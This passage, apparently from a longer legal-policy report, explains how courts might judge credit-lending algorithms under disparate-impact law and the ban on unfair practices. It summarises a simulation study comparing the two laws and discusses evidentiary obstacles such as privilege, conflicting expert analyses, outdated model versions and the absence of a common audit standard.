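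The three approaches are more useful to a judge together than separately. A failed input test identifies a suspicious variable, an outcome test shows whether the whole model causes a disparity, and retraining shows whether the lender could have avoided that disparity. Retraining fits existing law best because it directly addresses whether the lender had an alternative.

### Judging the same model as an unfair practice

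A claimant or state attorney general may also rely on the ban on unfair practices, as Massachusetts did in the Earnest case. The Federal Trade Commission Act and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 both contain such a ban, and every state has a similar law, though seven states exempt most lenders. Under the federal definition, a practice is unfair if:

- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers
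- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it

The Federal Trade Commission first used the federal ban on unfair practices to challenge discrimination in 2022, in a case against Passport Automotive Group. The CFPB added discrimination to its examination manual on unfair practices the same year. A federal court struck down the addition in 2023, and the agency dropped its appeal in May 2025. It therefore remains uncertain whether the ban covers discrimination.

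In *Algorithmic UDAP*, Talia Gillis, Riley Stacy, Sam Brumer and Emily Black simulated how a lender's model would fare under disparate-impact law and under the ban on unfair practices. They used three public datasets on income in the 1994 US census, German borrowers' credit risk, and mortgage approvals in the Boston area. For each dataset, they trained several kinds of model, some with methods for reducing disparities, and kept between 250 and 464 that were reasonably accurate. They then chose one as the lender's current model and asked which of the others the law might require the lender to adopt.

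#### Where the two laws diverged

The same gap may be enough to start a case under one law but not the other. On the German data, the researchers assumed that a gap of 10 percentage points between men and women would be enough for a disparate-impact claim, but that "substantial injury" might require 15. The current model's gap fell between the two, so only the disparate-impact claim could go ahead. The reverse could also happen, since a gap too small in practical terms for a disparate-impact claim might still seriously injure a few people.

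The laws also differed on alternatives. For disparate impact, the researchers set a limit on lost accuracy of up to two percentage points, whatever the reduction in disparity. For unfairness, they weighed one against the other, requiring between one and four points of reduction for each point of accuracy lost. Three invented alternatives show the effect:

| Accuracy lost | Gap closed | Disparate impact, two-point limit | Unfairness, one for one | Unfairness, four for one |
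|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.5 points | Qualifies | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |
| 3 points | 9 points | Does not qualify | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
| 1.5 points | 8 points | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies |

The simulations produced the same pattern. On the census data, one model that reduced the gap by only 0.75 points qualified under lenient disparate-impact limits but under none of the unfairness rules. On the German data, some models nearly eliminated the gap but lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, and only unfairness law could justify requiring them. On the mortgage data, one model improved both accuracy and fairness, so a lender would have had little excuse to reject it under either law.

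These results show that a lender could satisfy one law and break the other, but not how often that would happen. The researchers chose the thresholds for illustration and do not claim that courts would adopt them. They also measured accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions, which treats a default as no more costly than refusing someone who would have repaid.

#### What remains undefined

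The simulation left out the second element of unfairness, whether consumers could have avoided the injury. A lender might argue that a refused applicant could have applied elsewhere. The researchers reply that people cannot change their race and seldom know how a model judged them, and that many lenders may use similar models. The CFPB's manual once stated that consumers cannot reasonably avoid discrimination, but the agency has removed that sentence.

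The law also does not specify which benefits count. If a court counts all the savings from automated lending, almost any model will pass. The researchers count only the accuracy needed for the lender's specific purpose. It is also unclear how many points of disparity should offset a point of accuracy, or whether that rate should stay the same as the losses in accuracy grow. A lender preparing for both laws would therefore need to record how much each rejected model would have reduced the disparity, even if the model lost too much accuracy to qualify under the lender's own disparate-impact policy.

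### Obstacles in court

#### Privilege and trade secrets

The judge in *Mobley* refused to order Workday to disclose bias tests that its lawyers had used to give legal advice. A lender that protected its own tests in the same way would have trouble using them in its defence, because courts generally do not let a party rely on the helpful part of a privileged analysis and withhold the rest. If a lender searches 500 models under its lawyers' direction, it may have to disclose all of them to prove that none was better.

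A lender can reduce the problem by deciding, before testing begins, which work is ordinary model validation and which is legal advice. Both sides would then have access to the validation file. This would make the evidence more reliable but also give a cautious lender a reason to put less in the file.

Vendor secrecy need not prevent a fair test. An expert can learn more by running a model than by reading its code, so the vendor could provide a secure computer on which the expert changes inputs and compares decisions. To look for alternative models, the expert would also need the training data and permission to train new ones. A judge can limit who sees the material and forbid its use outside the case.

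#### Opposing experts

Experts can disagree in good faith because the law does not specify which applicants to compare. Suppose the raw gap in approval rates is 10 percentage points. It falls to 6 when an expert compares people with the same income and debts, and to 2 when the expert also matches their credit scores. The lender's expert will probably report 2. The claimant's expert may report 6, arguing that credit scores themselves reflect past disadvantage.

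Gillis notes that US appeals courts disagree on whether the comparison of similar people belongs to the claimant's initial case or to a later stage. A judge could reduce the dispute by ruling on the comparison group first, then requiring both experts to use the same data and the same untouched records for their final tests. Federal judges can also appoint a neutral expert. The judge would still have to make the value judgement, but would make it openly instead of choosing between two regressions.

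#### Models that have changed

By the time of a trial, the lender may have replaced the model several times. If a lender released a major version every eight months, as Upstart once did, the model that refused an applicant in March 2026 would be three versions out of date by March 2028. Tests of the current model would provide little evidence about that refusal.

The lender needs to keep each version of the model it used, with the dates of use, training data, settings and software. The random numbers used in training can also matter, because without them the same procedure may produce a slightly different model. A fairer model built in 2028 does not prove that the lender could have built it in 2026, because it may depend on data that did not exist then. If an expert can build a similar model from the 2026 data, the claimant has a much stronger case.

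#### Audits without a common standard

An independent audit would be stronger evidence if auditors had an agreed standard for credit models. Accountants can check a company's books against published rules, but an auditor of a lending model has to decide which tests to use, as Upstart's independent monitor did when it rejected the traditional model as a benchmark.

A judge should give little weight to a certificate that states only that a model passed. The audit report needs to identify the model version and data, explain each choice, include unfavourable results and disclose who paid for the work. It should also contain enough detail for another expert to repeat the tests and check whether a different reasonable choice, such as a threshold of 0.90 instead of 0.80, would have changed the result.
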